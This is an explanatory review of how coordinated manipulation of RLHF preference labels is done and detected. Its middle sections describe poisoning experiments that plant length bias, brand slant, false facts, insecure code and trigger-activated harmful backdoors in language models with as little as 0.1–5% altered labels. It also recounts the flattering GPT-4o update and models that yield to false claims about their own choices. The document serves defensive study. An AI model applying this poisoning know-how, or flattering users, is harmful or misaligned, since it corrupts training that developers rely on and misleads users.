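# Detecting coordinated manipulation of the human preference labels that train reward models

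## Preference labels, reward models and who can manipulate them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A company shows a person two answers to the same prompt and records which one they prefer as a preference label. With enough labels, the company can train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

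The method assumes that people mostly report what they prefer. In coordinated manipulation, several accounts or one automated source break that assumption by supplying false or slanted labels that serve a common aim, such as getting a claim into a chatbot's answers or ranking one company's model above another's. Many of the methods for spotting false preference labels started at online shops and film-rating sites, which faced fake ratings long before chatbots existed. How well these methods work on preference labels depends partly on how little information each label contains.

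### From a choice to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics behind the method, that developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers picked the second. The resulting label records the prompt $x$, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, but not the reason for the choice. The person may have cared about accuracy or caution, or just liked the longer reply.

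To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all labels of

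$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person picks the Ramaphosa answer, and the loss on the true label is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Training on that label widens the gap a little. If the label is flipped, so that the Zuma answer is recorded as the winner, the probability of the recorded choice falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.27 for the true label and 0.73 for the flipped one. The flipped label moves the gap nearly three times as far because it contradicts the model's current scores, and an honest label from someone with an unusual opinion has the same effect.

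Over many labels, the pushes balance at the score gap that best fits the labels. If 100 people judge this pair and 73 pick Ramaphosa, that gap is ln(73/27), about 1.0. If ten of those 73 switch sides, it drops to ln(63/37), about 0.53. Slanted labels on one subject can also shift the scores of answers that nobody compared, because a reward model computes its scores from features of the text that many prompts share.

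Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same labels without a separate reward model. It uses the loss above but replaces each answer's score with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the language model now writes that answer, divided by the probability that it did before DPO training.

### Where the labels come from

Developers control paid annotators more closely than any other source of preference labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail the working pipeline behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators either read a finished conversation or chatted with a character themselves, then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Their choices supplied the main reward signal. Meta gave models that predict users' reactions a supporting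 role, because user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas it could control the quality and make-up of annotators' labels in detail.

Annotators can slant preference labels, alone or in coordinated groups, and so can the firms that employ them and anyone who gains access to their accounts. The usual temptation is to save effort, and hostile intent is hard to document. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) induced harmful behaviour in models by altering as little as 0.5% of the data. They argue that the growing use of outsourced annotation makes such attacks possible, but they assume that a hostile annotator exists. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on image generators, explicitly treats an attacker's access to the crowdsourced workforce as a premise and "not a verifiable fact".

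Chatbot users also supply labels when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each label rates a single answer instead of comparing two, so developers usually train a model to predict how likely an answer is to receive that label. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained on the "Love" reactions that people gave the Meta AI chatbot. Meta used this model together with a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons. The developers applied no major filtering to the reactions and kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing their own biases. Nie and colleagues were more cautious, trying five kinds of user signal but relying on only two to select training examples: whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. They regard the use of such signals in reinforcement learning itself as an open problem.

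Anyone with an account can rate a model's answers, and the motive for manipulating those ratings could be commercial, political or mischievous. In experiments on small open models, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's votes could teach a model false facts if its developer trained on them. User feedback can also mislead when nobody is manipulating it, and a detector that looks for fake accounts would miss this. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the problem worse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

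Among sources of preference labels, public comparison sites are the most open. The best known is Arena, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena (The Decoder, *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. In the version that ran in 2023 and 2024, the visitor then pressed one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learned the models' names only afterwards (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Arena feeds the votes into a Bradley–Terry ranking, which gives each model one overall score instead of scoring every answer.

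A false vote cast to change a ranking on Arena's leaderboard could also end up as a false label in a training set. Arena shares some of the data it collects with model providers to help them improve their models. It has also trained its own reward model on data up to the end of April 2026, and its AutoEval service uses that model's scores in place of human votes on the model being tested.

The motives here are the clearest of the three. Rankings influence which model people use, which in turn affects a developer's publicity, funding and revenue (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*). Every major lab uses Arena, and its paid evaluation service has reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue, according to Constantin (2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Developers therefore have a reason to cheat, as do employees and enthusiasts acting alone. Gamblers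 do too, because they can bet on which AI model will be best. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* put trading on the November 2026 market at about 1.95 million dollars across two venues. An earlier market used the Arena leaderboard to settle bets, according to the rules on Accrue's page.

The sources also differ in the data available to a detector. An employer can know who its annotators are and how long each task took them. The Arena log that Chen and colleagues studied identifies a voter by a code derived from a network address, so an office that shares one address appears as a single voter and a person who switches addresses appears as several.

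### Four things that look alike

An annotator who disagrees with colleagues on two comparisons in five may be clicking without reading, expressing different tastes, trying to steer the model alone, or working with others to steer it. The labels look much the same in all four cases, but the right response differs.

Careless labels are close to random, so they narrow the better answer's lead without reversing it. In the pair above, 73% prefer Ramaphosa. If a fifth of all labels are random, his share becomes 0.8 × 73% plus 10%, or about 68%, and the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.8. If that fifth all chose Zuma instead, Ramaphosa's share would fall to about 58% and the gap to about 0.3. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found no study from which to estimate how common carelessness is on open sites.

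Honest annotators often disagree, even when they are careful. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer-science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on separate points such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, never rose above 0.27 and was sometimes negative, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Four students are a small sample, but annotators also disagreed in Meta's much larger operation, where Nie and colleagues had three people judge each comparison. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from about 67% to 71% on comparisons where all three annotators agreed, but accuracy stayed close to 59% when measured against the label of one annotator picked at random. If ordinary disagreement can hide a four-point improvement, it can probably also hide a modest slant in the labels.

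People also change their minds together, so a detector that treats any shared shift as suspicious can raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters also grew harsher over time. An investigator comparing new votes with old ones would have seen thousands of people turn against the same models at once, simply because they had got used to better ones. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This kind of false alarm is therefore likely to affect thumbs-down data more than comparisons.

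A single hostile labeller disagrees on purpose, and theorists have shown that labellers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a result closer to their own wishes by misreporting them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) summarises a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that RLHF is not strategyproof when people's choices are partly random, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Labellers can exaggerate their preferences. Somebody who would honestly choose one kind of answer 60 times in 100 can choose it 95 times, and no single choice need look false. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines misreporting over a labeller's whole pattern of preferences, because lying is hard to distinguish from correcting for noise in individual labels.

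Accounts that coordinate to manipulate labels favour the same target, perhaps within the same few hours, more often than unrelated accounts would. A detector can look for this pattern, which a labeller acting alone does not produce, but it can miss the whole group if it checks accounts one at a time. Agreement alone does not prove coordination, because annotators who follow the same written guidelines are supposed to agree, and fans of a new model may all turn up on the day of its release without anyone organising them.

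Zhao and colleagues think it may be easier to identify careless voters than individual careless votes. People who disagree about single answers tend to agree on which models are better overall, so a voter whose full ranking of models is unlike anyone else's stands out. This method needs a good number of votes from each person, and it would also flag sincere voters with unusual preferences.

### What a detection rate means

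Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of manipulated cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are manipulated, and it matters most to whoever decides whether to close accounts or discard labels.

A detector can do well on recall and false positives and still have poor precision. Take 1,000 labellers, of whom 20 are manipulators, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It catches 18 of the 20. It also flags 5% of the 980 honest people, which is 49. Of the 67 people under suspicion, 18 are guilty, a precision of about 27%. The detector has not malfunctioned. Honest people so outnumber manipulators that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. With the same two rates, precision depends entirely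 on how common manipulation is:

| Manipulators among 1,000 labellers | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Researchers often test on balanced data, half honest and half manipulated, because it is convenient, but this makes precision look better than it would be when manipulation is rare, as the bottom row shows. When manipulation is rare, cutting false positives usually improves precision more than raising recall does. With 20 manipulators, perfect recall would raise precision only from 27% to 29%, while a false positive rate of 0.5% would raise it to nearly 80%.

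All of these figures depend on knowing who the manipulators were. One way for researchers to know this is to plant the false labels themselves. Zhao and colleagues took about 55,000 real Arena votes, assumed that they reflected true preferences, and replaced some of them with random or hostile votes to see how the ranking changed. In a detection test built this way, recall is exact because the researcher knows every planted case, but it covers only the kinds of manipulation the researcher thought of. If some of the original votes were already false, any that the detector flags are wrongly counted as false positives.

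Other researchers have experts label suspicious accounts in real data. This captures real manipulation, but only the cases the experts notice. Suppose they find 10 of 20 manipulators, and a detector flags 9 of those 10 along with 3 of the 10 they missed. The reported recall is 90%, but the true recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the 3 extra catches are counted as false positives. The bias is worst when the detector uses the same clues as the experts, because both will then miss the same people.

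Confessions and leaked payment records are the best evidence that a particular account was dishonest. But they come from people who were caught or chose to talk, who may well have been clumsier than the rest, and they leave everyone else's status unknown. A researcher can measure how many of the confessed accounts a detector flags, but measuring its false positive rate requires a group of people known to be honest, and the lack of a confession is poor evidence of honesty.

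## Experiments on how few false labels change a model

The number of false labels a detector must catch depends on how many are enough to damage a model. Researchers measure this by altering part of a dataset, training a model on it and comparing that model with one trained on the original. Across experiments, the altered share that made a clear difference ranged from about 0.1% to about a third of the dataset. In the experiments at the low end, each attack had one narrow aim, and most also relied on other changes, such as adding a secret phrase to the prompts or writing answers for the purpose.

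### Random flips

Random label flips do the least damage per flip. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 training comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested both on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

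The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. Wu estimates that this gap halved at 16.3% false labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

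The two measures diverge because random errors narrow the better answer's lead but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are false. With 30% of labels flipped, the share preferring the Ramaphosa answer in the first section's example would fall from 73% to about 59%, and the score gap from 1.0 to about 0.37. That answer would still score higher, so an accuracy test would still count the pair as correct.

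If all the score gaps shrank in proportion, the reward model would still pick the same best answer out of several, so halving the gaps doesn't make it half as useful. In practice, some rankings do change. Wu's smaller model disagreed with its counterpart trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were flipped, and on 20% when 30% were flipped, though some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs.

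Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the clean reward model. A model trained with half its labels flipped did no better than picking at random, as expected, because such labels carry no information. More worryingly, the scores this model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

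These shares don't include the errors HH-RLHF already contained. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu estimates the existing noise at 10–15%.

### Why aimed flips need smaller shares

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, with 100 of them about the Ramaphosa pair and 73 of those 100 in his favour. Flipping 24 of the 73 leaves 49 for him and 51 against, so the majority now favours the wrong answer. Those 24 flips are 0.24% of the dataset. If they were spread at random over all 10,000 labels, on average only 0.24 of them would fall on this pair.

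Reward models generalise from one pair to another, so a manipulator need not have 100 labels on a single pair. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, by Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), shows how flips on different pairs combine. A true label and its flipped version push the score gap in opposite directions, and their strengths (0.27 and 0.73 in the earlier example) add up to 1 whatever the current scores are. Replacing one with the other therefore always changes the total push by exactly 1. For DPO on a log-linear model, a simple kind in which fixed features $\psi$ of the prompt and answer determine the probabilities, a flip likewise changes the gradient (the vector that training follows to adjust the model) by a fixed amount:

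$$\Delta g = \beta\,\big[\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the original winner, $y_l$ is the original loser and $\beta$ is the constant in the DPO loss. The effects of flips add up when their feature differences point in the same direction. Random flips have feature differences that point in many directions, and their main shared effect is to oppose the average effect of the honest labels, so they shrink score gaps in general without favouring any particular answer.

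The same reasoning gives a minimum number of flips. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the unaltered data at the manipulator's target model. The flips have to cancel this gradient, and each contributes at most $2\beta$ if no feature vector is longer than 1, so the manipulator needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. A target that contradicts many honest labels therefore takes many flips, but a target can take few if the honest labels contain little information about it. Sometimes no set of flips is enough, because the manipulator can only reverse comparisons already in the dataset. The result is exact only for log-linear models. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so the theory is a guide to the experiments but can't predict their percentages.

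### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest tests of this idea on language models, tried to make a model write longer answers. Longer answers seem harmless but cost more, because many AI services charge by length. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset about which answers are safer. Their method, RankPoison, chose pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF. Its answers grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and were longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts.

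The often-repeated 5% figure is correct, but the "random" flips used for comparison were not fully random. Wang and colleagues drew them only from pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so these flips also favored longer answers and lacked only the careful selection. The random flips made answers longer on 57% of prompts. Under the careful method, the reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% under that method, and to 13.7% with the random flips.

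A year later, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or criticize a named subject. Their six targets included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They added new comparisons rather than flipping labels, and used a language model to write the slanted answers. The additions made up 1% of a dataset taken from Reddit votes and 4.6% of one taken from HH-RLHF. On the HH-RLHF data, a clean reward model scored the slanted positive answer above the one people had originally chosen 31% of the time. The altered model did so 95% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

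The 1% figure understates how much slanted data the language model was trained on. Before reward training began, Baumgärtner and colleagues also trained it to imitate the slanted answers, which made up 5.1% of the data at that stage. An annotator who can only choose between two given answers couldn't have carried out this attack. It mainly threatens developers who download public datasets or accept contributed ones.

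In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the smallest share of false labels from this period, 0.3%, in an experiment that only flipped labels. (Junlin Wu, the first author, is not the Wu of the random-flip study.) They took the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest in a set of 30,000 comparisons and tried to push it to the top. They succeeded completely by flipping 0.3% of the labels, again with little loss of accuracy. They also pushed the highest-scoring answer to the bottom.

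That figure applies only to one target answer at a time in a single training run, and the team had access to the whole dataset when choosing which labels to flip. The dataset also contained many identical answers, so false labels on the copies all counted towards the same target. In two of the team's simulated-robot tasks, flipping 10% of the labels produced a success rate only slightly above 50%. The effect carried over to a language model trained with RLHF, though the team tested this with larger shares of flipped labels. The clean model gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised that rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

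### Secret triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that an attacker could plant one through preference labels, by adding a secret word to prompts and flipping their labels. The model then gave harmful answers to many kinds of requests, but only when the prompt contained the trigger.

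According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, that attack needed about 4% of the data. Their own much-quoted figure of 0.5%, or about 212 of 42,537 comparisons, also depends on a trigger, and it requires choosing the pairs with the help of a model already trained on the clean data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the Llama 2 model with 0.5% of its labels flipped in well-chosen pairs scored 3.42, about the same as the 3.43 for one with 4% flipped at random. After two passes, the well-chosen flips scored 2.09, barely more than the 1.99 for an equal number of random flips.

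Attacks without a trigger need far more false labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, even after choosing them carefully, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. They call this impractical for a real attacker. The analysis by Yang and colleagues suggests that a trigger helps so much because every false label shares a feature that no honest label has, so their effects add up and nothing in the honest data counteracts them.

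The 0.5% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can edit prompts as well as labels. Chatbot users write their own prompts, and so do annotators who chat with a model before rating it. An annotator who only judges finished conversations can't add a phrase, but RankPoison showed a weaker alternative that relies on an ordinary word already in the prompts. Wang and colleagues flipped only comparisons whose questions contained "How", and the resulting model gave longer answers to 70% of such questions and to 54% of others.

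### Close calls or clear ones

Results differ on which labels do the most harm when flipped. Wu's random-flip study also flipped 30% of the labels selected by score gap. Flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models. The smaller model then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its clean counterpart, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random (44%). Most of the signal remained after flipping the pairs with the largest gaps, with 23% of test pairs ranked differently.

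If that holds generally, manipulation is harder to detect. Honest annotators disagree most about close calls, so false labels on them stand out least.

Two of the earlier studies suggest the opposite. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment, flipping the labels on which the clean model was most confident did far more damage than flipping labels at random. Wang and colleagues flipped only pairs with small gaps because they expected this to do little harm to safety, and the reward model's accuracy hardly changed. The three studies had different aims, and Wu's flipped a much larger share of labels, so they don't directly contradict each other. But nobody has yet shown that a defender could safely check only the pairs with small gaps, or only those with large ones.

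### Slanted pairs and ordinary votes

More recent work has moved from dramatic attacks to small, ordinary-looking biases, such as a preference for certain formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every answer containing lists or bold text from a dataset of 71,600 comparisons. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred answer had a list or bold words. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 similar pairs for each format. An unbiased model would pick the formatted answer half the time.

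With no added pairs, the model picked answers with lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% with 0.14% added (about 100 pairs) and 77.5% with 0.7%. For answers with bold text, the rate rose from 57.5% to only 61% with 0.14% added, but to 88% with 0.7%. The pairs are so effective because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, so format is all the model can learn from them.

How much a detector helps depends on the shape of these curves, and so on which preference the manipulator wants to instill. Suppose somebody plants slanted pairs that make up 0.7% of the data, and a detector with 80% recall removes no honest pairs, leaving 0.14% slanted. That would undo about nine-tenths of the effect for bold text, but less than a quarter for lists.

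When Zhang and colleagues used their slanted reward models to train language models, the language models used more bold text and lists. The increase was largest with methods that repeatedly generated and scored new answers. The same problem can arise without planted pairs. In about 50,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. Some of that gap probably reflects voters' honest taste, and some may exist because better answers happen to use lists.

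The *LLM Hypnosis* experiments tested how much a user can achieve with votes alone. The user controls the question and the vote, but the model writes the answer. Hillel and colleagues mixed votes for false financial news into ordinary feedback and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. On two-option questions, the original model picked the false claim 34% of the time. After training with 100 hostile votes among 10,000 honest ones, it did so 73% of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of hostile votes and much less on their share of the data. The team suggests that honest feedback on other subjects does little to cancel votes that all push the same way.

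Those results overstate the risk, because a model's choice between two options is easier to influence than the answers it writes. When the team asked open questions about the financial news and an invented animal, the model mostly went back to what it had known before. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were hostile, only 16% of its open answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was a serious exception. When 200 of 2,000 votes were hostile, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

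The training method also mattered. Most of these experiments used a method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The false claim about the invented animal appeared in up to 65% of two-option answers with that method and about 11% with DPO, although the paper calls the effects comparable. The changes persisted in that they showed up later, in response to plain questions, but none of the reported experiments checked whether another round of honest feedback would undo them.

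### Several stages of training

Most of these studies altered the data at only one stage of training. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers first and on preference labels afterwards, often with data from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted the same secret trigger at both stages.

Altering the example answers and flipping preference labels each looked much weaker alone than combined. A backdoor planted in the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests seemed to vanish after DPO on clean preference labels, even with 4% of those examples altered. With 0.5% of the examples altered, about 22 in all, and 1% of the preference pairs flipped, a small model answered every harmful request that contained the trigger. Flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs without altering any examples made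 it answer 93% of these requests.

RLHF with a separate reward model was harder to corrupt. Flipping 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect unless the team had also altered the example answers. With both changes, the attack largely succeeded on the larger models, but the paper contradicts itself on whether it failed on the smallest. A developer who tests flipped preference labels with clean data everywhere else may therefore wrongly conclude that a few flips are harmless. The 5% result is also hard to reconcile with the 4% that Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute to Rando and Tramèr, which is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed threshold.

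The number of false labels may often matter more than their share, so this section gives the counts. Some can be calculated from the percentages and dataset sizes that the studies report.

| Study | False data | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Flips aimed at one answer | 0.3% | 90 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Added pairs favouring lists | 0.14% | 100 |
| Hillel and colleagues | Votes for false financial news | 1% | 100 |
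| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Selected flips with a trigger | 0.5% | 212 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Flips with a trigger, plus 22 altered examples | 1% | 425 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added pairs about a named subject | 1% | 3,500 |
| Wang and colleagues | Selected flips favouring length | 5% | 16,000 |
| Wu | Random flips, smaller model | 16.3% | 26,000 |

A handful of accounts could supply the false labels counted in the first few rows, and these labels are very hard to find by checking each one separately. If 90 of 30,000 labels were false, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch 81 of them and wrongly flag about 1,500 honest labels, a precision of about 5%. Detectors that look for accounts acting together have a better chance, because the aim that makes a few flips effective also gives those flips something in common.

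### Who would notice

Wu tested whether annotators, who might serve as a safeguard against false labels, notice when their own choices are switched. Psychologists first used this technique, called choice blindness, with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the comparisons, the next page showed them the answer they had supposedly picked and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected.

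The 50 participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of them missed all four swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. In 21% of the swapped trials, people's explanations drew on the swapped answer in this way. In another 34.5%, people described the answer they had originally chosen, apparently without realising that it wasn't on the page. In 35.5%, the explanations were too vague to show which answer they described. People caught the swap in the remaining 9%. Language models first sorted the explanations, though Wu reports that every classification of content was checked manually.

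The experiment suggests that if someone altered preference labels after annotators recorded them, through a hijacked account or a tampered interface, asking the annotators to review their recorded choices would catch few of the changes. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the participants' original choices may have been sincere. Swaps were probably easier to miss than they would be in some real jobs, because participants could no longer see the two answers side by side. Professional annotators may also be more attentive than people doing a short online task.

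Replacing people with language models didn't solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Some of the models that did well had relied on their own written reasoning, which was still in the conversation. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

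Statistical tests can detect damage that accuracy scores miss. Wu compared the answers that models trained on clean and corrupted labels gave to the same test pairs. With five training runs of each, the test detected random corruption at every level, including 10%. With a single run of each, it detected 10% corruption in 64% of attempts and 20% corruption every time. The method requires a clean dataset, or a model trained on one, for comparison, and a developer who had that would already have solved much of the problem. A positive result shows only that the two sets of labels differ, without identifying the false ones or proving that anyone planted them.

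Ordinary checks can also miss a shift in a model's behaviour that no attacker caused, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good before release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test that specifically measured flattery, and it released the update.

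## Simulated attacks on recommender ratings

Researchers have tested detectors for coordinated false ratings since the 2000s, mostly on recommender systems. In most tests, they add fake user profiles to real ratings from a public dataset and check which fakes the detector finds. The usual dataset, MovieLens 100K, holds 100,000 ratings of one to five stars that 943 people gave to 1,682 films in 1997 and 1998. Researchers treat every original rating as honest, so they know which profiles are fake.

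Shilling attacks exploit recommenders that predict what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Each fake profile gives the target film the top rating in a push attack or the bottom rating in a nuke attack. The profile also rates other films, known as filler items, to pass for an ordinary user. Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of genuine users, and filler size is the percentage of all films that each fake profile rates. On MovieLens 100K, an attack size of 5% means 47 fake profiles, and a filler size of 5% means each one rates 84 films, compared with 106 for the average genuine user.

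The standard attack types differ mainly in their filler ratings:

| Attack | Filler ratings | Other films |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Near the average of all ratings | None |
| Average | Near each film's own average | None |
| Average over popular | Near each film's own average, popular films only | None |
| Bandwagon | As in a random or average attack | Top ratings for a few very popular films |
| Segment (push) | Lowest rating | Top ratings for films that a chosen audience likes |

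### Scoring each user

The earliest score for spotting fake profiles, according to Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm*, is rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA). It measures how far a user's ratings lie from each film's average, with more weight on films that few people have rated. Yang (2015), in *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, gives the formula as

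$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{NR_i},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of films that user $u$ rated, $r_{u,i}$ is the user's rating of film $i$, $\bar r_i$ is that film's average and $NR_i$ is its number of ratings. In this invented example, a fake profile pushes film Z:

| User | W | X | Y | Z | RDMA | RDMA after a second, identical fake joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
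| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 | – | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 2 | – | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| Fake | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.167 | 0.094 |

The fake's ratings of W, X and Y equal those films' averages, so only Z adds to its score. Z has three ratings and an average of 3, so it contributes |5 − 3|/3, or 0.67. Dividing by the four films rated gives 0.167, the highest score in the table. A second identical fake raises Z's average to 3.5 and its number of ratings to four. Both fakes then score 0.094, the lowest in the table, and Ben and Cleo look the most suspicious. The example is tiny, but any group that supplies a large share of a film's ratings pulls the average towards its own ratings, and a score based on distance from the average then misses the group.

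Degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim) makes use of the group instead. It averages the similarity $s_{uv}$, usually a correlation, between a user's ratings and those of the $k$ most similar users:

$$\text{DegSim}_u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }k} s_{uv}.$$

Fake profiles generated from the same template tend to resemble their nearest neighbours more than honest users resemble theirs. In *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, Yang (2015) tested a detector that combines DegSim, a measure of this resemblance, with RDMA on a ten-point rating scale. When bandwagon profiles rated the target item 1, recall was close to 100% with almost no false positives at attack sizes of 17% or more. When they rated it 3, the detector flagged more honest users than two rival methods did, and its recall hardly rose with attack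 size.

Another method, Unsupervised Retrieval of Attack Profiles (UnRAP), uses a variance-based measure called the Hv-score:

$$H_v(u)=\frac{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u-\bar r_i+\bar r)^2}{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}.$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's average and $\bar r$ is the average of all ratings. The score is 0 if the user's likes and dislikes follow the film averages exactly, and above 1 if they are unrelated to those averages. The sum covers every film, rated or not. If missing ratings count as zeros, a film's average depends mostly on how many people rated it. Honest users mostly rate popular films, so a profile with randomly chosen fillers gets a high score. According to Yang's review of earlier work, UnRAP performs well on random and average attacks but poorly on bandwagon attacks with few fillers.

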